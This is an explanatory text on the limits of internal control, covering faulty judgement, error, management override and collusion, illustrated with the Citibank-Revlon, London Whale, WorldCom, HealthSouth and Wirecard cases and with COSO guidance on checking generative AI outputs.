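The hardest case is one in which the directors never set a limit. Deciding how much loss to tolerate was their job and lay outside internal control. But COSO lists a stated risk tolerance among the things managers may look for when they check that an objective is suitable, and it expects them to raise concerns with the people who set the objective. If the managers noticed that the limit was missing and said nothing, both the objective and the control over it were defective. Depositors and investors would be unlikely to learn this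 from the bank's Section 404 report.

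## Faulty judgement and simple error

The next two limits on COSO's list, faulty judgement and breakdown, can defeat a control even when everyone involved is honest. Faulty judgement is a bad decision made in good faith. A breakdown occurs when a control fails because someone misreads, forgets or mistypes something.

COSO attributes faulty judgement in business decisions to limited time and information, pressure, and managers' biases. Its examples of breakdown are more mundane. A supervisor who should investigate unusual items forgets one or gives up too early. A temporary worker covering for someone on holiday performs a check wrongly.

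Faulty judgement and simple error overlap, and COSO includes "mistakes in judgment" among the causes of breakdowns. One way to separate them is to ask whether someone else could have found a right answer at the time. If the furniture workshop's storekeeper records 180 boards as 200, anyone can recount them. If the owner decides to stop counting small deliveries because the supplier has been reliable for five years, a recount might find a missing board, but it could not show whether the time saved is worth the risk.

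COSO says that managers and staff use judgement to select controls and to assess whether those controls work, so poor judgement can weaken the checks that would otherwise catch other people's mistakes.

A bad result does not prove that the judgement behind it was bad. Suppose the owner sells on credit to 20 customers, and each has a 5% chance of not paying. The chance that all 20 pay is about 36%, so she will probably lose some money even if she has assessed every customer correctly. An examiner who starts from the unpaid bill may blame her for a sensible decision. It is fairer to ask what she knew about the customer, whether she had time to find out more, and whether anyone questioned the sale.

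### Three reviewers and 10,000 errors

Repeating a check can remove most simple errors. Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 errors in its records, and three reviewers look at every entry in turn. Each reviewer catches 90% of the errors that reach them, and staff correct whatever the reviewers catch. The number left is:

10,000 × (1 − 0.9)³ = 10

One error in a thousand gets past all three reviewers. This assumes that they fail independently, meaning the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error that the first one missed.

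Accounting researchers borrowed this kind of model from engineers, who calculate the reliability of a machine from the reliability of its parts. Seongjae Yu and John Neter published a probability model of internal control in 1973, and Barry Cushing published another in *The Accounting Review* the next year. Cushing also allowed for false alarms and for errors that staff find but fail to correct. The three reviewers catch 9,990 errors, but if staff forget to correct one in a hundred of these, about 100 remain in the records, ten times as many as the reviewers missed.

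Independence is a strong assumption even for honest reviewers. (Collusion breaks it deliberately.) Imagine that 500 of the 10,000 errors come from a mistake in the company's written instructions, so they look correct to anyone who follows them. Each reviewer misses all 500 but catches 9,000 of the other 9,500 when working alone. Every reviewer still has a 90% catch rate, but together they do much worse:

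| Reviewers | Errors left if failures are independent | Errors left if 500 look correct to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two | 100 | 526 |
| Three | 10 | 501 |

To detect the difference, the company would have to give several reviewers the same errors and see whether they missed the same ones. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal it. A fourth reviewer who follows the same instructions would add almost nothing, but someone who compared the entries with a different source, such as the suppliers' statements, might find many of the 500.

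Repeated review is less effective against faulty judgement than against simple error because the reviewers often share the same evidence as well as the same instructions. Three directors may each review and approve a proposal for a new factory without any of them checking the optimistic sales forecast it relies on. They also can't compare the forecast with actual sales until the factory has been open for a while. A director with different information or experience may still help, but nobody can reliably estimate how often that director would catch a faulty judgement.

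### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent about $894 million of its own money to firms that had lent to the cosmetics company Revlon. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what happened in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), its decision in the lawsuit that followed. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. The loan was not due for another three years, and Revlon wanted to pay only interest that day.

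One group of lenders was exchanging its share of the loan for a share in a new one. The easiest, and perhaps the only, way to process this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank.

Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review the transaction. An employee of Wipro, a contractor in India, entered it, his manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. Flexcube sent payments to outside parties by default. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, but they entered it in only one. The trial judge found that all three men wrongly believed one field was enough.

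If the three men had each had an independent 90% chance of spotting the mistake, the chance of all three missing it would have been one in a thousand. But they shared the same misunderstanding, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection against this error. A different kind of check, such as comparing the outgoing total with the interest money Revlon had sent that afternoon, would probably have been more useful than another approver.

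Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of investment managers refused to give back more than $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep it because Revlon seemed deeply insolvent and shares in the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of their face value. A district court ruled in the managers' favour in February 2021, and the Second Circuit vacated that ruling in September 2022, about two years after Citibank discovered the mistake.

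The Second Circuit called the mistake a "ministerial error", meaning a clerical one. That describes the payment itself, but faulty judgement may have contributed earlier. A procedure that makes staff enter a full repayment to pay some interest leaves little room for error, and someone at the bank had presumably judged it acceptable.

### JPMorgan's losses on credit derivatives

JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses involved more deliberate decisions. In 2012 the bank lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. Traders in London ran the portfolio for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The press nicknamed one trader the "London Whale" because of the size of his positions.

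At the end of 2011, senior managers wanted the portfolio to tie up less of the bank's capital. Selling the positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought others that they expected to offset the risk. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2013 that the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

JPMorgan set limits on the portfolio's risk and had staff monitor them. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of those limits in the first four months of 2012, so the bank had plenty of warnings. In January, the portfolio exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose in a day under normal conditions. The bank raised the limit temporarily and then adopted a new model that roughly halved the estimate.

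The new model also contained a simple error. According to the bank's inquiry, staff operated the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result.

A second person could have found the spreadsheet error by checking the formula. Deciding whether to sell the portfolio at a loss in January was harder, because the managers did not know how the market would move and the traders had arguments for waiting. The limits could make managers consider the question, but the managers still had to use their own judgement. It is also uncertain whether everyone acted in good faith. American authorities accused two former traders of hiding some of the losses, then dropped the cases in 2017.

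### What automation changes

Software is good at preventing slips because it performs the same comparison every time and doesn't get tired. In the workshop, the three-way match will catch an $800 overcharge as reliably on a Friday afternoon as on a Monday morning, if someone has entered the order and the delivery correctly.

Software applies a rule consistently, which becomes a problem when the rule is wrong. Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a year and its clerks mistype one in 200, making 50 scattered errors. It replaces them with software that reads every invoice correctly but treats one supplier's euro prices as dollars. If that supplier sends 600 invoices, the company has 600 errors, all in the same direction. These are easier to repair than the clerks' errors because staff can correct the rule and run it again on all 600 invoices, but only after someone notices the mistake.

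KPMG explains that automated controls depend on general IT controls, which protect the systems and data behind them. For example, a company may require a second person to approve any change to a control's matching rules. People still have to understand the results. COSO describes one breakdown in which a company changes an automated control before training its staff to recognise signs that it is malfunctioning.

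Generative AI, which produces text, code or other content from patterns learned in data, lacks some of the consistency that made earlier automation attractive. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts it with older software bots that follow fixed rules. A generative system's outputs are probabilistic and can be "confidently wrong", and its performance may change when a supplier updates the model. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence of later performance than it would be for a rule-based bot. COSO suggests that ordinary automation may be the better choice for tasks it can handle.

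The guidance also warns that automation can spread errors and bias at scale. In one illustration, an accounting team uses generative AI to estimate expenses from past invoices. A supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, and the system stops recording the monthly expense. Staff find the omission when they compare the month's figures with what they expected. They add an alert for changes in billing patterns and have a manager review the system's logic at the end of each month.

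People who check the output of generative AI for errors may trust the system too much. COSO lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the technology's risks. It recommends treating the system's outputs as claims that need evidence, with more human checking where the risk is greater.

How a reviewer checks the AI's work matters as much as having a reviewer. COSO distinguishes a manager who approves the AI's matches using only the AI's output from one who first repeats the matching, on all the items or a sample. Suppose the system matches 10,000 entries and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who repeats every match and catches 90% of the errors misses ten. A reviewer who looks only at the system's explanations might miss nearly all 100, because a wrong match can come with a plausible explanation.

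Repeating a random 5% of the matches is a compromise that takes less work than repeating them all. The sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 100 errors, which should alert a careful reviewer to a problem, but on average it will include only five of them. If the system had made only ten errors, the chance of including any would fall to about 40%. Sampling is much better for detecting a common fault than for finding a few unusual mistakes.

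Companies can also have staff review only the doubtful cases. In another of COSO's examples, a system records a match automatically if its confidence score is above a tested threshold, and passes the rest to staff. This saves work, but a wrong match with a high score never reaches a reviewer. The company therefore also has to sample the automatic matches, and COSO's example includes this sampling after any change to the threshold.

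A second AI model can provide another check, and COSO recommends comparing the outputs of independent models. The assumption behind the three reviewers applies here too. In one example, a finance team's cash forecast is wrong because the AI used payment terms from an outdated contract. A second model that read the same contract would probably make the same mistake. COSO's remedy is to make the models use a current, checked set of contracts.

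The forecast also shows how generative AI can introduce simple errors into decisions that depend on judgement. A manager who sees a well-written analysis may not realise that one of its assumptions came from the wrong document. For important forecasts and analyses, COSO calls for review by qualified people, sources for the main claims, and a record of any disagreement among reviewers. It also recommends comparing forecasts with what later happened. That comparison can reveal a persistent bias, but usually only after managers have acted on some of the forecasts.

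## Management override

Management override occurs when a manager uses their authority to bypass a working control for an illegitimate purpose. Unlike faulty judgement and simple error, override is deliberate, and it is often carried out by someone whose instructions staff normally follow.

### Override and legitimate intervention

According to COSO, managers override controls for personal gain or to make the organisation's performance or compliance look better than it is. For example, they may want to reach the profit target their bonuses depend on or hide a breach of a loan agreement.

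COSO distinguishes override from "management intervention", in which a manager departs from a procedure for a legitimate reason. No set of procedures can anticipate every event, so an organisation needs someone who can make exceptions. Suppose a storm closes the port and the furniture workshop runs out of oak. The owner buys 50 boards from a merchant who is not on the approved list, checks the price herself and writes the reason on the order. She has bypassed the supplier check, but anyone who reads the file can see what she did and why. It would be override if she later told the bookkeeper to record a $30,000 sale that never happened to support her loan application.

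COSO says managers generally intervene openly but usually leave overrides unrecorded, intending to cover them up. Records matter because nobody can observe a manager's intentions directly, but they aren't conclusive, since a dishonest manager can write down a false reason and an honest one in a hurry may write nothing. A company can reduce the doubt by having someone outside the manager's authority review a log of every exception. Any exception missing from the log would then need explaining, whatever its purpose.

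### Authority over the controls

Many controls depend on one person being able to refuse another. The workshop's bookkeeper can reject an invoice that the production manager wants paid, because he doesn't set her salary. She would find it much harder to reject an entry that the owner wants. *Achilles' heel*, Morrow's article on fraud prevention, points out that the managers who design and implement controls can also bypass them. Managers also decide who may see which records and hire the people who perform the controls.

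Adding more checks below such a manager helps little. Three independent reviewers might let through only one honest error in a thousand, but if all three work for a finance director who orders them to pass a false entry, they may all pass it. Some might refuse, and others might join in, making the override collusion as well. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Management Override*, a guide for public bodies, warns that unchecked override can cancel out other controls. It adds that the person responsible may be an elected official, or just someone with a strong personality.

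Override also limits what an auditor can learn from testing. The PCAOB says managers are in a "unique position to perpetrate fraud" because they can override controls that otherwise appear to work. An auditor who tests 100 payments and finds that staff properly approved all of them has good evidence about routine payments, but almost none about an adjustment that the finance director orders after year-end.

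A company will need some exceptions to its controls, so it cannot solve the problem of management override by forbidding them all. It can give someone other than the manager making the exceptions the power to see and question them. When that manager is the chief executive, this has to be the board or someone who reports to it.

### Three routes into the accounts

The most direct way to falsify accounts is a journal entry, an adjustment made straight to the ledger. A purchase involves an order, a delivery record and an invoice, but a quarter-end adjustment may need only a senior manager's instruction. *Guidance issued on management override of internal controls*, a notice about advice from the AICPA, describes fictitious entries that overstate revenue or understate expenses as one of the most common kinds of override. The finance chief and the controller, who runs the accounting department,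 generally devise these entries.

Managers can also bias an estimate. Suppose customers owe a retailer $100 million. If the finance director expects 5% of it to go unpaid, the retailer records a $5 million expense. If he expects 3%, the expense is $3 million and profit is $2 million higher. Either figure might be reasonable, so it is hard to prove he chose the lower one to meet a target. The bias becomes easier to see if his estimates turn out too optimistic year after year.

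Unusual transactions give managers another way to override controls. A company might sell a warehouse carried on its books at $10 million to a friend of the chief executive for $15 million, with a secret promise to buy it back. It would report a $5 million profit on what was really a loan. The contract and the bank transfer would be genuine, so someone checking the paperwork would find nothing wrong.

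### WorldCom, 1999 to 2002

Managers at WorldCom, a telecommunications company, used journal entries to carry out one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), the report of a committee of new directors, identified more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries. The investigators could not interview the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, or the controller, David Myers, so their account relies on documents and on employees who agreed to talk.

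Most of the false entries reduced WorldCom's "line costs", the cost of carrying calls and data, which made up about half of its expenses. Investors watched these costs as a percentage of revenue. The true figure was typically above 50%, but WorldCom kept reporting about 42%.

In 1999 and 2000, managers did this mainly by misusing accruals, which are amounts a company sets aside for bills it expects to receive. If the bills turn out smaller than expected, the company can release the surplus and report lower costs. Sullivan, Myers and Buford Yates, the director of general accounting, had staff release accruals without establishing that there was a surplus, or use accruals meant for other expenses. These releases cut reported line costs by about $3.3 billion.

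The appeal court's decision in Ebbers's criminal case, *458 F.3d 110*, describes how pressure to meet earnings estimates passed from Ebbers down through the company. When Sullivan told Ebbers that meeting expectations would require an improper adjustment to revenue, Ebbers replied, "We have to hit our numbers." Soon afterwards Sullivan reported that line costs would be almost $1 billion higher than expected, and Ebbers repeated that the company had to meet its earnings estimates. Sullivan then told Myers, Yates and two of their subordinates, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, to reduce the line costs in the ledger, and they cut them by about $828 million.

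By the end of 2000, WorldCom had almost run out of accruals to release. Sullivan turned to capitalising line costs, which means recording them as assets. A company that spends $100 million to rent network capacity for a quarter should deduct the whole amount from that quarter's profit. If it wrongly treats the payment as an asset with a ten-year life, it deducts only $2.5 million a quarter. WorldCom's own policy prohibited capitalising line costs, and Myers and Yates had rejected the idea in July 2000 because they could find no accounting rule to support it.

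On 17 April 2001, WorldCom's managers still expected line costs of about 50% of revenue for the first quarter. Nine days later the company reported 42%. Staff repeated the entries for four more quarters, with growing reluctance:

| Quarter | Line costs recorded as assets | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | $544 million | A manager booked the entries from a one-page list of amounts and accounts |
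| Second, 2001 | $560 million | Employees began telling one another about their concerns |
| Third, 2001 | $743 million | Myers gave a colleague the expected figure on a Post-it note |
| Fourth, 2001 | $841 million | Property accountants would not make the entry, and Vinson made it |
| First, 2002 | $818 million | Normand would not pass on the order, others refused it, and Vinson again made the entries |

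The entries totaled about $3.5 billion. In three of the five quarters, they turned a pre-tax loss into a profit. For the first quarter of 2002, WorldCom reported a profit of $240 million instead of a loss of $578 million.

WorldCom had a control over capital spending. Managers normally approved and tracked each project with an "Authorization for Expenditure". Sullivan's entries went straight into the general ledger without one, so property accountants had to create matching assets by hand. They labelled some of these assets "SS Capacity", which employees said stood for Scott Sullivan Prepaid Capacity.

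Managers also kept the entries away from people who might question them. In July 2001, Myers told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security not to let internal auditors see the area that contained corporate adjustments. In August, the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, sent its plan to test certain construction accounts, and staff moved the capitalised costs out of those accounts before the tests. Staff had capitalised nearly $2.7 billion by 6 February 2002, when, according to Auburn University, Andersen told the board's audit committee that WorldCom's processes for line-cost accruals and capitalisation were effective.

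WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the fraud in late 2001. During a review of capital spending, they received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion to "Corporate". One of them asked what it was for, but Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got. In their final report, the auditors gave the figure as $174 million and stated in a footnote that it excluded line costs and other items.

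Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, brought forward a second review in May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned. A manager told her team that "prepaid capacity" explained part of a difference between two spending reports. Sullivan asked her to delay the audit, but she carried on. One of her auditors, Gene Morse, got access to the computerised journal and quickly found the first entry because it was a huge, round sum. On 17 June, Cooper and a colleague asked Vinson, then Yates, then Myers to explain the entries. Myers said that he had no support for them and was not going to create any.

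The audit committee met three days later. Sullivan argued that the costs belonged with future revenue, but KPMG, which had replaced Andersen as auditor, rejected the argument. WorldCom announced on 25 June that it would restate its accounts, and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. A jury convicted Ebbers of fraud, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison, according to Quimbee's summary of *United States v. Ebbers*.

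WorldCom shows how override works, but it is weaker evidence that override can defeat a good control system, because WorldCom's controls were poor. The accounting staff regularly booked entries of hundreds of millions of dollars based on only an email or a spoken order. If the company had required supporting documents for every large adjustment and had an independent person check them, Sullivan would have had to forge the documents or persuade that person to cooperate.

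### COSO's studies of fraud

COSO has sponsored two studies of how often senior executives take part in accounting fraud. Both relied on enforcement releases from the SEC. The newer one, by Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, compared its results with the earlier period:

| | 1987–1997 | 1998–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with alleged fraud | 294 | 347 |
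| Chief executive named | 72% | 72% |
| Finance chief named | 43% | 65% |
| Either or both named | 83% | 89% |

The figures imply that the SEC named both executives in about 32% of the earlier cases and 48% of the later ones. The median fraud in the later period involved about $12 million and lasted two years. Myers told WorldCom's auditors that the entries were hard to stop once they had begun, and the same may be true of smaller frauds. A company that hides $10 million of costs this year has to hide a similar amount next year or explain why its costs have jumped.

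These studies cover only frauds that the SEC detected and chose to pursue. The cases understate chief executives' share of fraud if chief executives hide it better than their subordinates do, but overstate it if the SEC prefers cases against prominent people. Most defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the SEC named some executives in its releases for only limited involvement.

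The studies support the narrow claim that when the SEC finds fraud in a company's published accounts, it usually traces the fraud to the people with the most authority over the controls. The percentages don't measure how common fraud is, and thousands of public companies filed accounts in those years without any such allegation.

### Defences at board level

The AICPA's guide for audit committees, *Management override of internal controls* (2005), calls override "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention" in its subtitle. A company with strong controls over its staff can still be exposed to its most senior managers. According to Compliance Week's *What Management Might Expect From Audit Committees*, the guide set out six measures for the committees, one of which was to improve members' knowledge of the company. The article told managers to expect more sceptical questions. ASIS International's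 *Tips for Tightening Fraud Controls* (2006) reported that some of the largest American corporations had begun to instruct their audit committees to look for overrides.

WorldCom had an audit committee, but its members met for as little as three to five hours a year and did not understand the company's finances well. Management also designed the false entries to make the figures look normal. A better-informed committee might have asked how line costs could stay at 42% of revenue while the industry was in trouble. The members acted within days of hearing about the entries in June 2002.

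Outsiders will find it difficult to tell which audit committees would notice an override. The Journal of Accountancy (1999) reported that in COSO's earlier study, a quarter of the companies accused of fraud had no audit committee, and most of the committees met about once a year. By the later study, nearly all companies had one. Beasley and colleagues compared companies accused of fraud with similar companies that were not, and found that the committees in both groups had about three members and met nearly four times a year. Having a committee of the usual size that meets the usual number of times is therefore poor evidence of protection against override. The finding doesn't show that audit committees are useless, because almost no companies lacked one for comparison.

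Employees can use a whistleblower channel to tell directors what managers are hiding. Employees in at least three WorldCom departments knew about the capitalised costs, and any one of them could have alerted the board a year earlier. Under the company's policy, they were supposed to go to their manager, the human resources department or the legal department. Beresford and colleagues learned of only two complaints about accounting that reached human resources. The company took no action on either, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards. Others kept quiet because they feared for their jobs.

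A channel for reporting override is useful only if it leads to someone the accused manager does not control. The AICPA published a companion guide on anonymous reports, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Issues Guidance on Management Override Of Internal Controls, Whistleblower Issues*. Anonymity gives less protection when few people know about the override. If only four accountants have seen an entry, the finance director can probably guess who reported it.

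Internal auditors can look for override if they do not depend on the managers they are examining. At WorldCom, the internal auditors reported in most respects to Sullivan, and one employee said they had wanted to avoid digging in his "backyard". Property accountants who disliked the entries knew about this reporting line and did not take their concerns to internal audit.

Even so, internal audit exposed the fraud. Cooper's persistence mattered, as did her ability to go directly to an audit committee member, who encouraged her to continue. Access to the ledger may have mattered just as much. An operations manager who received full access that spring found the same kind of entries within minutes. A company that makes its internal auditors report to the board should therefore also ensure that no executive can restrict which records they see. The WorldCom case cannot show how much each change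 would achieve, because Ebbers had already left and a new outside auditor had just arrived.

### Audit procedures aimed at override

Outside auditors must also look for override. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the standard on fraud in audits of public companies, covers the three routes into the accounts. Auditors examine journal entries and other adjustments, check estimates for bias, partly by comparing last year's estimates with what happened, and assess whether significant unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose. This work is in addition to any response to a specific fraud risk, so auditors must do it even when managers seem honest. In Britain, *Management override*, guidance from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, likewise describes managers as uniquely placed to commit or conceal fraud because they can override controls.

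The way auditors choose journal entries to test affects what they find. If a finance director adds five false entries of $100 million each to a company's 100,000 genuine ones, a random sample of 100 entries has only about a 0.5% chance of including any of the five. A search for entries above $50 million would find them all.

A finance director who expects that search could split the same $500 million into 5,000 entries of $100,000. The search would miss all of them, but a random sample of 100 entries would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one. Using both methods makes the fraud harder to hide. The auditor must still recognise a false entry, though, and the finance director may have forged an invoice to support it.

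The PCAOB notes that management override can happen in unpredictable ways. Auditors also benefit from making their choice of tests hard to predict. When Andersen showed WorldCom's staff which accounts it planned to test, they had time to move the costs to other accounts.

### Whether admitting the limit excuses auditors

COSO and the PCAOB list management override as an inherent limitation of internal control, which seems to give auditors a ready excuse after any fraud by a chief executive. Investors might reasonably complain that the profession has exempted itself from responsibility for the frauds that matter most to them.

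The PCAOB treated the inherent limitations of internal control as a reason to do more work. Its 2004 standard, which the SEC published, called them "known features of the financial reporting process" and concluded that companies could design safeguards to reduce the risk, though not eliminate it. COSO likewise expects managers to choose controls that minimise the limitations as far as practical. The fraud standard similarly requires auditors to carry out procedures to address override because ordinary controls may not stop it.

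The WorldCom case suggests that these duties make it easier to hold an auditor responsible. Andersen rated the risk of fraud at WorldCom as no more than moderate and did not test enough to find the fraud. The ledger contained hundreds of huge, round entries without proper support, including one of exactly $560 million on 17 July 2001. If the rules only required an auditor to respond to the risks it had identified, Andersen could have used its risk rating to defend its limited testing. When a rule requires tests of journal entries in every audit, an inspector can ask which entries the auditor examined and why it left out the largest ones.

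The objection still has force when an auditor has done all the required work and missed the fraud anyway. The auditor may have met the standard, but the investors have still lost their money. COSO's fraud studies can't show how often this happens. They record the type of audit opinion each company received. Nearly all the companies accused of fraud had a clean opinion on their last set of false accounts, but an opinion does not show how thoroughly the auditor looked for override.

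## Collusion

Collusion means two or more people acting together to defeat a control that relies on them to check each other. It can overlap with management override, as it did at WorldCom, but it doesn't require authority. Two junior employees can collude without any manager knowing.

### Controls that rely on separate interests

Teaching material from the Open University lists the usual ways to segregate duties. People who hold an asset should not keep its records or authorise transactions in it, and people who design a computer system should not work in the department that uses it. Each separation relies on the second person having no reason to hide what the first one does.

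In the furniture workshop, the supplier delivered 180 boards and sent an invoice for 200, and the three-way match blocked the $800 overcharge. If the supplier pays the storekeeper half of the $800 to record 200 boards, the order, delivery record and invoice all agree, so the software approves the invoice and the owner pays $8,000. An auditor who tested the match would find that it worked as designed.

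Two signatures give little protection if the signers want the same thing. They may be relatives, or two managers whose bonuses depend on the same sales figure. Other controls still work because they don't depend on the colluders. If the office manager counted the oak boards without warning, she would find 20 missing. The software would still block payment to an unlisted supplier, unless someone who could change the supplier list joined the scheme.

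### Who colludes with whom

Collusion among staff usually involves theft. The workshop's production manager could order more oak than he needs and take some home, while the storekeeper records the stolen oak as used.

Managers who collude often aim to improve the reported results. The 2012 draft of *Internal Control* describes sales managers and the managers of an operating unit colluding to meet a budget or an incentive target. Subordinates may help because they share the bonus or are afraid to refuse. The control fails in either case, but frightened subordinates have more reason to report the scheme if someone offers them protection.

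Outsiders who join a scheme can supply false evidence as well as money. Auditors generally trust a bank's letter or a customer's confirmation more than a manager's word, because banks and customers normally have no reason to lie. A colluding supplier, customer or bank employee can therefore mislead people who would have doubted the company's own records.

### Shared failures and extra reviewers

Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of improper payments together miss only 0.1%. To allow for shared failures, engineers split a component's failure rate into one part that affects it alone and another that affects every component at once. If the reviewers share 5% of their misses, all three let the same 0.5% of improper payments through (0.05 × 0.1). Each also misses about 9.5% independently, and the chance that all three do so is 0.095³, or about 0.09%. The combined rate is:

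0.05 × 0.1 + 0.095³ ≈ 0.59%

This is almost six times the independent rate, even though 95% of each reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the others. Adding reviewers soon stops helping:

| Reviewers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if reviewers share 5% of their failures |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 1.40% |
| Three | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| Four | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Five | 0.001% | 0.50% |

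The rate cannot fall below 0.5%, however many reviewers the company adds. Halving the proportion of misses that reviewers share, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower the rate more than adding reviewers would. Three reviewers who share 2.5% of their misses let through about 0.34%, which is less than five who share 5%.

Averages also understate the damage, because people who collude choose which payments to send through. Of 10,000 improper payments, the three reviewers miss about 59, including 50 shared failures. If colluders are behind those 50 and pay themselves $20,000 each time, the company loses $1 million. The other nine might be ordinary overcharges of $200 each, costing $1,800 in all.

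An extra reviewer can make collusion harder to arrange. A thief who needs three accomplices has to approach three people, any of whom might tell the owner. If each has a 20% chance of telling, the thief has an 80% chance of approaching one person without being reported, but only a 51% chance of approaching three. This protection disappears if the reviewers are already friends, or if a manager can pick reviewers who will cooperate.

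### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects fraud cases from its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers, in 143 countries and territories. Members investigated them between January 2024 and September 2025.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses | Median time before detection |
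|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million | 12 months |

The median loss with three or more people is almost six times the loss with one. Part of the increase may reflect the number of people sharing the money. Split between two people, the median loss for pairs is about $62,500 each, not much more than a lone fraudster takes. The median for three or more people is $108,000 each if split three ways, so larger groups seem to steal more per person, although the figure would be lower for groups of four or five.

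In ACFE's cases, the median time before detection was a year, whatever the number of perpetrators. A bigger group has more people who might talk, which should shorten a fraud, but also more people who can hide it, and these effects may cancel each other out. The larger groups' losses were higher because they stole faster, at about $27,000 a month compared with $4,600 for one person.

Fellow employees made up 48% of the accomplices, vendors 29% and customers 11%. The median loss was $200,000 when the accomplices were fellow employees, $240,000 when they were vendors and $372,000 when they were customers.

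These figures come from members' reports about cases they worked on, not from a random sample of frauds. Employers may be more willing to pay for an investigation when the loss is large, and a long investigation is more likely to find a second or third participant. Either would make collusion look more expensive than it is. The data exclude undiscovered schemes, so the 12-month median cannot show how long collusion usually lasts. The share of cases with more than one perpetrator was highest in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia and lowest in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, so the near-even split between lone and joint frauds depends partly on where ACFE members work.

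### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German card payment processor, admitted on 18 June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing from trustee accounts in Asia, and it collapsed a week later. According to *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, all the financial documents for those accounts were forged. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion.

Prosecutors in Munich allege that Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and others booked billions of euros of invented revenue over several years. finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that most of this revenue supposedly came from three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which Wirecard said processed card payments for it in Asia. The prosecutors believe the aim was to keep a loss-making company running with large bank loans, according to finanzen.at's *Urteil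 im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026).

Invented revenue brings in no cash, and an auditor will normally look for the cash. Wirecard said that its share of the partners' income went into accounts that a trustee held as security against refunds. The trustee was an outside company, so its letters about the balances looked like independent evidence. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the Singaporean bank that supposedly held the money to confirm the balances for 2016 to 2018. A court in Singapore later convicted the trustee company's director of falsifying letters about the accounts.

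By the end of 2019 Wirecard had a new trustee, and the money was supposedly in two banks in the Philippines. In April 2020 KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate after critical press reports, said it could not establish whether the partners' revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. EY then pressed for better evidence, and in June both banks said that the account documents were false and that Wirecard was not a client. Each bank also said that one of its junior employees appeared to have been involved. If so, an auditor who asked someone at the right branch could still have received a false answer.

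Braun denies the charges. He says the partner business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a former board member who fled in 2020, diverted the profits without his knowledge. Oliver Bellenhaus, who worked for Wirecard in Dubai and is also on trial, has testified that Braun took part. In September 2026, finanzen.at reported, the presiding judge said the court had found no sign of either the partner business or the diversion Braun alleges. The court planned to give its verdict in January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). The verdict will bear heavily on who was responsible, but in both accounts several people inside and outside Wirecard cooperated to deceive others.

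### HealthSouth's "family meetings"

Collusion can also involve a whole finance department. HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its profits for years when its true results fell short of investors' expectations. According to the complaint that the SEC filed in March 2003, senior accounting staff met each quarter to decide which entries would fill the gap. They called these "family meetings" and themselves "family members".

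The group knew the auditors questioned additions to a hospital's fixed assets only above a certain amount, so it kept each false addition below that amount. Adding more accountants would not have helped if they had joined the group too. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former finance chiefs. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of the accounting fraud in 2005.

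### What auditing standards expect

The PCAOB warns in its standard on fraud that collusion may lead an auditor who has done the work properly to accept false evidence. Several employees may give the same misleading explanation, or an outside party working with management may return a false confirmation. The PCAOB also notes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in detecting forgery. An audit can therefore meet the standard and still miss a fraud that depends on collusion.

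After Wirecard collapsed, EY called the fraud elaborate, said it involved people at several institutions around the world, and argued that even very thorough procedures might not uncover collusion. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator nevertheless concluded that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

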